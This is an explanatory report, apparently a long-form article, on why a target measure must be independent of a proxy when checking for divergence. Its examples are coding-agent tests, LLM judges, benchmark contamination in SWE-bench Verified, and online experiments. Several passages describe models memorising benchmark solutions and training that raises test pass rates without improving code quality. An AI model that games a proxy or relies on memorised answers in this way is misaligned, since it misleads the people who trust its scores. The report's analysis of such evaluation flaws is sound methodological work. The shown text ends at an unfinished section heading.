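# Identifying proxy-target divergence: why the target measure must be independent of the proxy

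## What is compared, and what the observed agreement contains

A proxy is a score that people use in place of something harder to measure, called the target. Schools use exam marks in place of knowledge, and developers of AI systems use benchmark scores in place of the abilities they hope a system has. The substitution is harmless as long as the proxy tracks the target. Proxy-target divergence occurs when it does not. Identifying divergence means establishing whether a particular proxy fails to track its target, in what respect and how badly.

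The usual check on a proxy is to measure the target another way and compare the two sets of scores. But the second measure has errors too. Large errors make the scores disagree even where the proxy is fine, while errors that the proxy shares make them agree even where both are wrong. So an analyst can't say much about the proxy from the agreement alone.

### Target, proxy and target measure

A coding agent is an AI system that writes code from a description of a fault or a wanted feature. A company wants to know whether the agent's submissions are fit to use, meaning that its engineers could put the code into the product and maintain it. Fitness for use is the target, $T$, which nobody can observe directly in the code. The company can cheaply run a suite of automated tests, small programs that check whether the code returns the right output for chosen inputs. The share of tests that a submission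 passes is the proxy, $P$. To find out how good the tests are, the company asks experienced engineers to read and grade a sample of the same submissions. Their grades are the target measure, $M$.

$M$ and $T$ are distinct, which is easy to forget because expert grades are often called "ground truth". A reviewer who has twenty minutes to read four hundred lines will miss things, and two reviewers will sometimes give the same submission different grades. Since the submission has only one degree of fitness, at least one of those grades is wrong.

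Psychologists call a property like $T$ a "construct", a general attribute that people do not observe directly but measure through items that depend on it. *Validity*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on AI measurement, applies the term to AI evaluation. As an example of checking a score against an external criterion, it gives this same comparison of an automated coding benchmark with expert review of the same code. The chapter also acknowledges that a trustworthy criterion is often lacking, since anyone who already had a perfect measure of reasoning ability would not need the benchmark.

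Checking that the tests give stable results would not let the company skip the reviewers. The same chapter has an example of why. Suppose someone scrapes the items of a coding benchmark from a popular programming-tutorial site, and the top models are those whose training data included the site. The rankings barely change between runs and every internal consistency check passes, but the scores reflect memorised solutions. Only a comparison with something outside the benchmark could reveal this.

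A judge is the person, model, rubric or test suite that assigns a score. A selection rule determines which cases, tasks or candidates enter a comparison. In the example, the test suite is the judge for $P$, the engineers are the judges for $M$, and the selection rule might be "every submission from March that compiled".

### Three claims that go by the name of divergence

When people say that a proxy has diverged from its target, they may mean that the two differ in level, produce different rankings or respond differently to optimisation. Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others. Suppose three agents pass 60, 70 and 80 per cent of the tests.

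If the three agents' code is fit to use in 40, 50 and 60 per cent of cases, there is a gap in level, because the tests overstate fitness by 20 points for each agent. The score of 80 is then too high as a forecast of how much code will survive in the product, but the scores can still be used to choose the best of the three agents.

If the shares of fit code were instead 70, 80 and 60 per cent, the tests would be right on average, because the test scores and the shares both have a mean of 70. But the ranking would be wrong, because the agent with the highest test score would write the worst code.

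To claim that the proxy and the target respond differently to optimisation is to claim something about what happens when someone trains, searches or selects for a high proxy score. Say the company trains its third agent further, and the share of tests it passes rises from 80 to 95 per cent while the share of fit code stays at 60. Even a careful comparison made before the training might not have predicted this. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) put such questions in causal terms in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. The effect of a change in training is the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it, which here is 15 points for $P$ and zero for $T$. A researcher who replaces the real outcome with one that is easier to measure risks estimating the wrong effect. Their example is predicting a model's full benchmark score from a small subset of the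 questions. The predictions fail for the best-performing models, so a developer who optimises for the predicted score may overlook the best model.

In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat this kind of divergence as common to failures of benchmarks and failures of reward-based training. In both, selection or optimisation exposes a mismatch between the proxy and an independently measured target. They link this divergence to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, but add that a symptom alone does not show which mechanism produced it. The independence of the target measure is central to their formulation, and it matters just as much for the claims about level and ranking.

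Level gives the easiest illustration. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined what happens when one language model's answers serve as the answer key for grading other models. The judge marks an answer correct whenever it matches its own, so some correct answers lose credit and some wrong ones gain it:

$$\text{judged accuracy}-\text{true accuracy}=\Pr(\text{same wrong answer})-\Pr(\text{model right, judge wrong}).$$

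Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model is right on 60 per cent of questions and the judge on 80 per cent. Both are right on 55 per cent, only the model is right on 5 per cent, and both give the same wrong answer on 10 per cent. The judged accuracy is then 55 + 10 = 65 per cent, five points too high. If the two never gave the same wrong answer, it would be 55 per cent, five points too low.

In the study's data, each judge systematically overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. A proxy that overrated the weaker models by a similar amount would therefore show no gap in level when checked against such a judge. The study recommends calibrating the error for each pair of model and judge against real answer keys, which is possible for multiple-choice questions but much harder for "fit to use".

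### Variance, correlation and measurement error

Most checks of a proxy report a correlation, $r$, which is the covariance of two sets of scores on the same cases divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. The covariance is the average product of each case's differences from the two means. It is positive if submissions that score above average on one measure tend to score above average on the other. The standard deviation, $\sigma$, is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared difference between the scores in a set and their mean.

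Adding 20 points to every test score does not change $r$, so a correlation cannot be used to detect a gap in level between the proxy and the target. It is evidence of how well the proxy ranks cases. It is evidence of how the target will respond to optimisation only to the extent that the pattern among the observed cases survives the optimisation, which is a separate question.

Measurement error is the difference between a score and the quantity it should capture. An error that is the same for every case only shifts the overall level of the scores. Only errors that vary from case to case affect a correlation, and random ones weaken it. *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology* gives a simulated example with 200 people and two tasks. The true scores have a correlation of 0.7 in the population and 0.71 in the sample. Adding random error to both tasks lowers the correlation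 among the same 200 people to 0.41.

Charles Spearman, an English psychologist, described this loss in 1904 and published a formula to correct for it. Spearman (1910) argued that a correlation has little scientific value if it depends as much on how efficiently someone measured two things as on the things themselves. He also recorded that the formula had met with much opposition, but it still entered the textbooks. Yule's *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* derives the weakening and notes that "no mere increase in the number of observations can in any way lessen" it.

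Yule's derivation explicitly assumes that, of the two true values and the two errors, only the true values correlate with each other. Without this assumption, the observed correlation can be too high as well as too low.

### The decomposition

Write each score as a signal plus an error:

$$P=U+a,\qquad M=T+b.$$

The company ran forty particular tests, but it could have written forty others, used another test harness, or chosen the tasks by another rule. $U$ is the score that a submission would receive on average over all the items, judges and selection rules that the proxy could have used, and $a$ is the amount by which this particular choice happened to raise or lower the score. $U$ is still not the target, because even an average over every test that anyone might write could leave out whether a colleague can understand the code next year. The correlation between $U$ and $T$ is the true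 agreement, $\rho$, which is what the company wants to know about its tests. The error $b$ is the difference between the reviewers' grade and the submission's real fitness.

The signal share of a measure is the fraction of its variance that is not error:

$$R_P=\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma_P^2},\qquad R_M=\frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_M^2}.$$

$R_M$ is stricter than the "reliability" that many studies report. A reviewer who always favours long comments may give repeatable grades, but that preference still counts as error in $R_M$.

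Now assume that the errors $a$ and $b$ are unrelated to $U$ and $T$. They may still be related to each other, and the correlation between them is the shared error, $c$. The variances then simply add, $\sigma_P^2=\sigma_U^2+\sigma_a^2$, so the error in $P$ makes up the fraction $1-R_P$ of its variance, and likewise for $M$. The covariance of the two scores has four parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(P,M)=\mathrm{Cov}(U,T)+\mathrm{Cov}(U,b)+\mathrm{Cov}(a,T)+\mathrm{Cov}(a,b).$$

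The assumption makes the two middle parts zero, which leaves $\rho\,\sigma_U\sigma_T+c\,\sigma_a\sigma_b$. Dividing by $\sigma_P\sigma_M$ gives

$$r=\rho\sqrt{R_P R_M}+c\sqrt{(1-R_P)(1-R_M)}.$$

The term with $\rho$, which is Spearman's, is the true agreement reduced by the noise in both measures. The term with $c$ comes entirely from error, and it is zero if the errors are unrelated or if either measure has no error.

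*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* derives a similar result, in which each variable has its own error plus an error common to both. The variance of the common error is added to the covariance if that error moves the two variables in the same direction and subtracted if it moves them in opposite directions, so $c$ can be negative. For example, code full of defensive checks might time out in one unusually strict test suite but impress the reviewers. Such errors make the two measures agree less than they should.

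In terms of the formula, "independent" means that the errors in the grades are unrelated to the errors in the test scores, i.e. $c=0$. The company does not want the grades themselves to be statistically independent of the test scores, since that would show only that one of the two is worthless.

The assumption about the errors is fairly safe for $a$. If the tests are a random draw from all the tests the company could have used, $a$ averages out to zero for every submission, so on average it has no relation to $U$ or $T$. No similar argument applies to $b$. Reviewers who avoid very high and very low grades make errors that depend on $T$. A worse problem arises if the test writers and the reviewers all work from one specification that omits something important, such as what should happen when the disk is full. Every test suite that anyone writes from it will then reward code that ignores full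 disks. This bias is part of $U$, because no choice of tests removes it, and it is also part of the reviewers' errors. $\mathrm{Cov}(U,b)$ is then positive, which raises $r$ without appearing in $c$. The formula above therefore covers only the simple case, and a value of zero for $c$ rules out shared error only as far as the assumption holds.

### Two cases with the same correlation

Suppose the tests have a signal share of 0.8 and the expert reviews have one of 0.5, so half of the variance in the reviewers' grades is error. Then $\sqrt{R_PR_M}=\sqrt{0.4}=0.632$ and $\sqrt{(1-R_P)(1-R_M)}=\sqrt{0.1}=0.316$. Now suppose two companies both have these signal shares. The first has a sound proxy, and its reviewers' errors are unrelated to the tests' errors. The second has a mediocre proxy, and its reviewers make many of the same mistakes as the tests.

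| | Sound-proxy case | Shared-error case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True agreement, $\rho$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Shared error, $c$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| Part of $r$ from true agreement | 0.569 | 0.316 |
| Part of $r$ from shared error | 0 | 0.253 |
| Observed correlation, $r$ | 0.569 | 0.569 |

Both companies observe a correlation of 0.569, and both are likely to misread it. The company with the sound proxy may well decide that its tests are only a moderate guide to quality, when the shortfall from 0.9 is all noise, most of it in the reviews. The company with the shared error may be satisfied with a moderate positive correlation against human experts, although four ninths of it comes from mistakes the two measures share.

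The difference matters when someone uses the scores to choose between submissions. If $U$ and $T$ are jointly normal, the submission with the higher $U$ in a random pair is also the fitter one 86 per cent of the time in the sound-proxy case and 67 per cent of the time in the shared-error case. Flipping a coin would pick the fitter one 50 per cent of the time.

Better reviews would reveal the difference between the two companies. With an error-free target measure ($R_M=1$), the shared-error part of the formula vanishes and $r$ becomes $\rho\sqrt{0.8}$, which is 0.80 for the sound proxy and 0.45 for the mediocre one. Improving the reviews therefore lowers the observed agreement in the shared-error case. A team that picks its reviewing procedure by how well the grades match the tests would mistake the improvement for a decline and undo it.

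More data of the same kind does not help. With 100 submissions the standard error of $r$ is about 0.07, and with 10,000 it is about 0.007, but in both cases the estimate closes in on 0.569. Nor does it help to look past the correlation at the whole scatter of points. If the signals and errors are jointly normal, and the two companies' scores have the same means and variances, then the two sets of points come from one and the same distribution, and any statistic that an analyst could compute from them behaves identically. (With other distributions the shapes might differ in some detail, but to exploit that, the analyst would have to know the shape of the errors beforehand.)

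The reason is that there is one equation and more than one unknown. With these signal shares the formula reduces to $r=0.316\,(2\rho+c)$, so every combination with $2\rho+c=1.8$ produces the same correlation, for instance $\rho=0.7$ with $c=0.4$. This also assumes the analyst knows $R_P$ and $R_M$, which usually need estimating too.

Statisticians call a quantity like this unidentified. The textbook chapter *Validity* gives a parallel example with four test items, where "two related abilities" and "one general ability plus some specific ones" can imply exactly the same correlations among the items. To tell a sound proxy from shared error, the analyst needs information beyond the two scores, such as another measurement whose errors have a different source.

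### Agreement that is too high

Psychologists took much longer to formalise shared error than noise, although they had long suspected it existed. In 1920 E. L. Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and voice quality correlated at 0.63, which he thought absurd. He attributed this to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression of a person influences every specific rating. But he had only common sense as grounds for rejecting the possibility that clever teachers really do have pleasant voices.

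Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, gave a way to test whether agreement between measures comes from a shared method. They described every test as a trait-method unit, meaning that some of the variation in its scores comes from the trait it is meant to measure and some from the procedure, which would also affect measurements of quite different traits. They proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. If different traits correlate strongly under one method and weakly across methods, the method is producing the agreement.

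The tables they assembled from earlier research were not encouraging. In data that Kelley and Krey published in 1934, schoolchildren rated each other on courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Correlations between different traits within the peer ratings ran from 0.63 to 0.78, while correlations for the same trait between the peer ratings and the association test ran from 0.10 to 0.16. Some of this drop reflects the problem Spearman identified, that measurement error lowers correlations, because the association test had reliabilities of only 0.28 to 0.42. But measurement error cannot explain all of it. If reliability is taken as the share of a score's variance that is signal, two measures of exactly the same trait with unrelated errors would still have shown correlations of roughly 0.5.

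A smaller example in the same paper is closer to the case of the company with a single number. Burwen and Campbell (1957) interviewed 57 people about their attitudes to their fathers and to their bosses, and the two attitudes had a correlation of 0.64. They also measured both attitudes with a checklist of descriptive traits. When one attitude was measured by interview and the other by checklist, the correlation was only 0.19 or 0.08, depending on which method was used for which attitude. The interview and checklist measures of attitude to boss had a correlation of −0.10. On its own, the 0.64 would look like decent evidence for a general attitude towards authority. Campbell and Fiske remarked that most researchers report their evidence as isolated correlations, which tend to hide how poor the measurements are.

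They treated independence as a matter of degree and did not require it to be perfect. Agreement is reliability when the methods are nearly identical and validity when they are maximally different, and most real comparisons fall somewhere between. If two methods overlap a little, every correlation between them rises, but an analyst can still check whether the correlations for matching traits are higher than the rest. The result is weaker than an estimate of $\rho$, but they thought it might be all one could hope for in practice.

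By then, educational testers habitually trusted the external criterion. Gulliksen (1976), in *When High Validity May Indicate a Faulty Criterion*, objected that test developers usually accept the criterion as final and revise their tests until the tests agree with it. He pointed to numerous tests that predicted the criterion poorly even though their content and earlier data suggested they should predict it well, and to others that showed the opposite pattern. Changing the criterion often reversed these results. He advised evaluating the criterion when developing any aptitude test, particularly if a validity coefficient looks inappropriately high or low. This suggests an easy first check for the company with the coding agent, which is whether the number of comment lines predicts the reviewers' grades better than the tests do. If it does, the grades are the first thing to investigate.

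*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compares models' questionnaire answers about themselves with ratings of samples of their behaviour. The self-reports converged with ratings by other language models, but not with human ratings of the same samples. An evaluator who had used only model judges would have concluded that the questionnaire was valid. Response length, formatting and markers of enthusiasm did not account for the convergence, although the model judges relied heavily on length when rating verbosity. Their verbosity ratings correlated with raw response length at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the human raters.

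Shared error probably explains these results, but the contrast between the two kinds of judge is not enough to establish it. Human ratings can be noisy, and a low $R_M$ would pull their correlation with the self-reports towards zero even if the self-reports were accurate. Ruling that out requires knowing how much of the variation in the human ratings is error.

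## When proxy and target measure share items

Two measures can share errors even when different judges produce the scores, because both may rest on the same tasks, the same people or the same stretch of text. Suppose the company from the coding example wants to rank twenty agents. It gives each agent 100 tasks and uses the average share of tests passed as the proxy. Then its engineers grade the agents' code for the same 100 tasks. One agent is good at handling dates, and a dozen of the tasks happen to involve dates, a much larger share than in the company's ordinary work. The agent's code for those tasks passes the tests and gets high grades. The tests and the engineers both assessed the code correctly, but both scores overestimate how well the agent would do on the company's work in general.

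Whether the overlap matters depends on the question. If the company wants to know whether code that passes the tests is good code, the engineers have to grade the same submissions that the tests ran on. The overlap is a problem when the claim is about something wider than the sampled items, such as the agents themselves. The errors $a$ and $b$ then include chance variation from which tasks were drawn, and if both measures use the same tasks, the two errors share that variation.

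### How much correlation overlap produces

To see what overlap can do by itself, take the extreme case in which all the agents are equally good and the scores contain nothing but luck. Let the proxy be the average of $n$ items and the target measure the average of $k$ items, with $m$ items in both. Assume that every item score has the same variance $s^2$, that scores on different items are unrelated, and that a shared item contributes the same score to both averages. The covariance of the two averages is a sum over all pairs of one item from each set, divided by $kn$. Pairs of different items add nothing, and each of the $m$ shared items adds $s^2$:

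$$\mathrm{Cov}(P,M)=\frac{m s^2}{kn},\qquad \sigma_P=\frac{s}{\sqrt n},\qquad \sigma_M=\frac{s}{\sqrt k}.$$

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

$$r=\frac{m}{\sqrt{kn}}.$$

Two sets of 100 tasks with 30 in common therefore correlate at $30/\sqrt{100\times100}=0.30$, although neither set of scores contains any information about which agent is better. To save money, engineers often grade only some of the proxy's tasks. If they grade 30 of the proxy's 100 tasks and no others, then $k=30$ and the correlation rises to $30/\sqrt{100\times30}=0.55$.

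In practice, tests and engineers will not give a shared task the same score. If their scores for the same task have a correlation of $\lambda$, the correlation from luck alone becomes $\lambda m/\sqrt{kn}$. With $\lambda=0.5$, it would still be 0.27 for the engineers' 30 tasks.

When the agents differ and the only error comes from which tasks are drawn, this quantity is the shared error $c$ in the earlier decomposition. Suppose both measures have a signal share of 0.8. The 30 shared tasks then add $0.30\times0.2=0.06$ to the observed correlation. Larger task sets reduce this effect even if the overlapping fraction stays the same. With 300 shared tasks in two sets of 1,000, $c$ is still 0.30, but the error variance falls to a tenth. The signal shares rise to about 0.976, and the overlap adds only 0.007.

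The above assumes that items are unrelated. Results on tasks from the same code repository tend to be good or bad together, so the chance errors in two sets can be correlated even if the sets have no tasks in common. This is why tasks are split by family.

### A score and a label from the same text

In text, the shared item can be as small as a stock phrase. Some AI systems answer easy questions with a small language model and pass hard ones to a larger, more expensive model. To find the hard questions, a developer can have two small models answer each question and pass on those where the answers differ most. *Auditing Proxy-Based Validation Across Text Spans* (Weon and Kang, 2026) examines one such score, which measures how much the opening words of the two answers differ. A developer would usually validate this score against an easily computed label, such as whether a refusal phrase appears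 in only one of the answers. Weon and Kang call this label a proxy because it stands in for a judgement of the complete answers, but in this report's terms the score is the proxy and the label is the target measure.

They report agreement as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the label has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. An AUC of 0.5 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect.

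On XSTest, a set of prompts for finding models that refuse too readily, the score for the first 50 characters of the answers had an AUC of 0.985 against a keyword label from the same 50 characters. Its AUC was 0.592 against a judge's decision, based on the complete answers, about whether exactly one of the two models had refused. One pair of answers suggests why. Asked for the best way to steal a car, one model began with a remark about its thinking process and the other with "I cannot provide instructions". These openings received the maximum difference score, and the keyword rule flagged the pair because only one opening contained a refusal phrase, but both models went on to refuse. Eleven of the thirteen pairs that the keyword rule flagged were like this.

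But refusals are hard to label. Human checkers found that the models disagreed on 2.8 per cent of prompts in a sample, whereas the judge had found disagreement on 15.6 per cent. Weon and Kang therefore ran their main test on correctness, with two small models answering 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require facts from several passages. They computed the label by searching the text for the correct answer, and used a judge to decide whether the answers were in fact correct. They varied only the number of opening characters used to compute the score and the label, and kept the models, the scoring method, the label's rule and the judge's decisions fixed.

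At 50 characters the AUC was 0.697 against the label and 0.513 against correctness, a gap of +0.184. A developer who looked only at agreement with the label would have picked this version as the best, although it was no better than chance at measuring correctness, its intended purpose. From 120 characters onwards the gap was at most +0.045. The appearance of the answer in the text doesn't seem to explain the drop, because only 21.4 per cent of the 120-character openings contained the correct answer.

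Computing the label from the whole answer reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it, because the whole answer includes the opening. Weon and Kang instead applied the label's rule only to the text after the characters they had scored. The table shows the gap for each version of the label, meaning how much further the score's AUC was from chance when measured against the label than when measured against correctness.

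| Characters scored | Label from the same characters | Label from the whole answer | Label from the later text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | +0.184 | +0.016 | +0.121 |
| 80 | +0.116 | −0.008 | +0.073 |
| 120 | +0.015 | −0.007 | +0.009 |
| 200 | +0.023 | −0.020 | +0.026 |
| 600 | +0.030 | −0.004 | +0.038 |

(From 120 characters on, many answers end before the later text begins, so Weon and Kang draw no verdict from those rows.)

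The gap at 50 characters was only +0.016 because the score predicted neither the whole-answer label (AUC 0.529) nor correctness (0.513), so it should not be read as a clean result. With the label taken from the later text, the AUC was 0.634 and the gap was +0.121, which means that removing every shared character reduced the gap by only about a third.

The rest of the gap can arise because a model's opening words predict the words that follow. Some of that prediction would be legitimate, since a hard question might produce both unusual openings and a missing answer. Weon and Kang tested how much of the gap correctness could explain by shuffling the later-text labels among cases with the same correctness verdict. In 95 per cent of the shuffles the gap was below +0.014, far short of +0.121. Deleting the models' stock openings from the text reduced the gap to +0.070, while deleting the same number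 of characters at random hardly changed the score's agreement with the label. They could not identify what produced the remainder. Separate text is therefore a weaker guarantee of independence than separate customers or separately drawn tasks, because the same model wrote both parts in one go.

Overlap in the text is not always harmful. Weon and Kang also trained a scorer on complete answers to HotpotQA and to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with labels produced by searching those same answers for the correct one. The gaps were +0.048 and −0.008, neither distinguishable from zero. Searching the complete answer roughly measures correctness because correctness depends on what the complete answer contains, whereas the first 50 characters often contain little more than a stock phrase.

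Weon and Kang acknowledge most of the study's limits. If a gap remains with the later text, their method can't distinguish a label that measures the wrong thing from an opening that merely predicts later wording. Their twenty comparisons all come from one pair of small models, and thirteen were inconclusive. They could show that the score failed to rank correctness while still ranking the later-text label in only one comparison, HotpotQA at 50 characters. They added five of their decision rules after seeing results, and no deployed system uses a 50-character word distance to choose between models. It is also unclear how often published validations have this flaw, because Weon and Kang looked at 38 papers on passing questions between models and found none that had released the individual answers needed for the check.

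### Effects estimated on the same customers

In online experiments the shared items are people, and the error they introduce has a simple formula. Suppose a shop tests a new page design by showing it to a random half of its customers and the old design to the other half. The estimated effect on a metric is the difference between the two groups' averages. The shop cares about a long-term outcome, such as customer spending over several years, but it wants to decide within weeks, so it needs a faster metric as a proxy. To choose one, it checks whether the designs in its past experiments that had a large estimated effect on, say, clicks also had a large estimated effect on spending.

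Each experiment is now a case, and each customer is an item. The effects on clicks and spending are measured on the same customers. If chance puts too many keen shoppers into the group with the new design, the design will seem to raise both clicks and spending.

Let $\tau$ be a true effect and $\hat\tau$ its estimate, let $n$ be the number of customers in each experiment, and let $\omega$ be the covariance of the two metrics across customers within a group. Each group has $n/2$ customers, so the covariance of its two averages is $2\omega/n$, and taking the difference between two groups doubles it. The covariance of the estimated effects across experiments is then, on average,

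$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\tau^{P},\hat\tau^{M})=\mathrm{Cov}(\tau^{P},\tau^{M})+\frac{4\omega}{n}.$$

The observed covariance is the covariance of the true effects plus that of the sampling errors. Bibaut, Chou and colleagues (2024) derive this result in *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* and point out that the sampling-error part is often large in digital experiments, where true effects tend to be small compared with the noise. That part is $4\omega/n$, where $n$ is the number of customers in each experiment, so adding more experiments to the archive does not shrink it. Even if no design had any effect, the correlation between the estimated effects across experiments would equal the correlation between clicks and spending across customers. The overlap formula gives the same answer, because $\lambda m/\sqrt{kn}$ equals $\lambda$ when every customer is in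 both averages.

The sampling-error part of the covariance reflects an individual-level association, in which customers who click more also spend more. The true-effect part reflects an experiment-level association, in which designs that raise clicks also raise spending. Only the experiment-level association justifies using clicks to choose between designs. A misleading headline could raise clicks but lower spending, even though the shop's keenest customers click more and spend more whichever headline it uses.

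To estimate the experiment-level part alone, Bibaut and colleagues adapted the jackknife, a technique that leaves out one observation at a time. First they multiply each customer's values by 2 if the customer saw the new design and by −2 if the customer saw the old one, so that the average over all customers is the estimated effect. Let $x_i$ and $y_i$ be the resulting values of the two metrics for customer $i$. The product of the two estimated effects is

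$$\hat\tau^{P}\hat\tau^{M}=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}x_i y_j .$$

Most of these terms combine two different customers, whose errors are independent. The shared error comes from the $n$ terms with $i=j$, which multiply a customer's clicks by the same customer's spending. The jackknife leaves those terms out by multiplying each customer's $y_i$ by the average $x$ of everyone else in the experiment:

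$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}y_i\,\bar x_{-i}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}x_j y_i .$$

Its expected value is the product of the two true effects. Averaging it over the experiments and subtracting the product of the overall mean effects gives the covariance, with a small bias that shrinks as the total number of customers in the archive grows. Bibaut and colleagues also describe a simpler estimator, which subtracts an estimate of the sampling-error covariance and assumes this covariance is the same in every experiment.

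### When removing the shared error makes the choice worse

In *The Noise Is the Signal*, Provenzano (2026) measured how much the shared customers matter, using 262 experiments from one consumer platform. The target was short-term profit, and there were 69 candidate proxies. On half of the experiments, Provenzano ranked the candidates by how closely their estimated effects had tracked the effects on profit. On the other half, Provenzano used each candidate to decide which changes to launch. The candidate's reward was the average estimated effect of the launched changes on profit. The ranking method's score, called its held-out reward, was the rank correlation between its ranking and the candidates' rewards.

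The ordinary correlation had a held-out reward of 0.562 when the launch decision and the profit estimate came from the same customers, and 0.249 when they came from separate customers in the same experiments. More than half of the apparent success was due to the overlap. Holding out whole experiments did not prevent this, because the overlap was inside each experiment. A calculation with every true effect set to zero confirms that the overlap was the cause. With the same customers used for both, the median candidate still showed an apparent profit of 0.83 standard errors per launch, and all 69 candidates appeared profitable.

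Removing the shared error from the ranking step made the rankings worse. When all methods were scored on separate customers, those that removed the whole sampling-error covariance had rewards of 0.124 to 0.211, compared with 0.249 without correction. The highest rewards, about 0.305, came from two measures that used only the association between the sampling errors, which the corrections remove, and not the estimated effects.

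Provenzano explains this with two candidates, of which A is truly the better:

| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariance of true effects | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Covariance of sampling errors | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Observed covariance | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

With unlimited experiments, both the observed and the corrected covariances put A first. With a limited number, the observed covariances are noisy. Subtracting the sampling-error covariance leaves that noise almost unchanged, because the amount subtracted is estimated very precisely from millions of customers. But the subtraction reduces the difference between the candidates from 0.8 to 0.2. To rank them as reliably as before, the platform would need a standard error a quarter of the size, which takes sixteen times as many experiments. For example, if the noise in the difference is normal with a standard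 deviation of 0.4, the uncorrected comparison puts A first 98 per cent of the time and the corrected one 69 per cent. A more accurate estimate of the shared error would not help, since the example already assumes a perfect one.

The example works because the candidate with the stronger individual-level association also has the stronger experiment-level association. Provenzano tested whether this held in the archive by randomly splitting each experiment's customers into two halves, then estimating the effect on the candidate in one half and on profit in the other. Across candidates, the agreement between halves had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the correlation of the sampling errors. Having 69 candidates makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because 55 of them are combinations of the same 14 metrics. For those 14 alone, the rank correlation was 0.50, with a 95 per cent interval from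 −0.10 to 0.90.

The result should not hold in several cases, such as that of the misleading headline, where the two associations point in opposite directions. If the sampling-error covariances in the table were swapped, the observed covariances would be 1.4 for A and 1.8 for B. The uncorrected ranking would be wrong, and more experiments would only make the platform more confident in it. When Provenzano set the sampling-error covariance to zero in a simulation based on the archive, the uncorrected method ordered only 60 per cent of pairs correctly, down from 82 per cent, and did worse than most of the corrections.

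Correction also helps once there are enough experiments, or the target is measured well enough, to reveal the smaller differences. In this archive, only about a tenth of the variance in the estimated profit effects was signal. With a target this noisy, a slope based on Bibaut and colleagues' simpler estimator did not outperform the uncorrected ranking even at 1,000 simulated experiments. It did so at 262 experiments when the signal share was 0.60, and at 50 when the share was 0.95, although a second way of calibrating the simulation changed these thresholds. Bibaut and colleagues had tested their estimators in simulations where, by Provenzano's reconstruction, the signal share was above 0.97, so the two papers do not contradict each other.

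The study is only suggestive evidence about other platforms. It covers one archive, in which a few experiments carry so much weight that the effective number of experiments for the median candidate is about ten. No correction's held-out reward differed from the uncorrected ranking's by a statistically significant amount. Provenzano relies instead on the overall pattern across seven methods, whose simulated and real differences had a rank correlation of 0.93.

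Even if the finding holds widely, it is about choosing among candidate proxies. A team that wants to know whether its existing proxy has diverged from the target needs the size of the experiment-level association, and the correction is appropriate for estimating it. Candidate A is the right choice in the table, but its observed covariance is twice the true covariance.

### Exposure in training

Two sets of tasks with no items in common can still have related errors because of the models' training data. Suppose the company takes its proxy tasks from public code and checks the results with a second set, also from public code but without any duplicates, so the overlap $m$ is zero. A model trained on the published solutions to both sets will do well on both. If some models have had more of this exposure than others, the two sets will give similar rankings that partly reflect exposure.

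OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) documents such exposure in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of 500 tasks from twelve open-source projects. Each task gives a model the description of a real bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether the model's own fix works. Because the projects are public, many model developers train on them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task's text. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the fix, including line numbers.

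OpenAI also examined the tests for 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4 per cent. In one task, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct repair that uses another name fails. Such flaws give an advantage to a model that has seen the original repair, because it can reproduce the required name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not ask for, and the model's written reasoning included the parameter and roughly which software release had introduced it.

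Expert review of the same submissions would not expose the problem. A remembered repair is usually good code, since the project's maintainers accepted it, so the engineers would be right to grade it highly. As with the memorised tutorial solutions in the textbook example, people go wrong when they use the score to judge how the model would do on tasks it has not seen.

The audit shows that exposure occurred but not how many points it added to scores. OpenAI says that models which had seen the problems were more likely to succeed, but it doesn't give the size of the difference, so nobody can subtract it from a published score. The 59.4 per cent figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI picked because a model had struggled with them. That is 82 tasks, about 16 per cent of the benchmark, and the audit did not cover 362 of the benchmark's tasks. For new evaluations, OpenAI favours tasks that experts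 write privately. The company with the coding agents could do the same by having its engineers write tasks from its own unpublished code, as long as no developer has used that code for training.

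## When proxy and target measure share judges

Private tasks reduce the risk of exposure, but errors also come from whoever assigns the scores. Suppose the company wants a proxy that covers more than its tests do, so it has a language model score each submission for quality. To check these scores, the company needs a target measure, which also requires a judge.

A company that uses a model's score as its proxy could get its target measure by asking the same model for a second, more careful verdict. It could also use a different model that also overrates tidy formatting, or ask its engineers to grade after showing them the first model's score. Each of these choices can raise the agreement between the two measures without improving the proxy, but they do so through different parts of the covariance and have different remedies.

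### From a judge's habits to shared error

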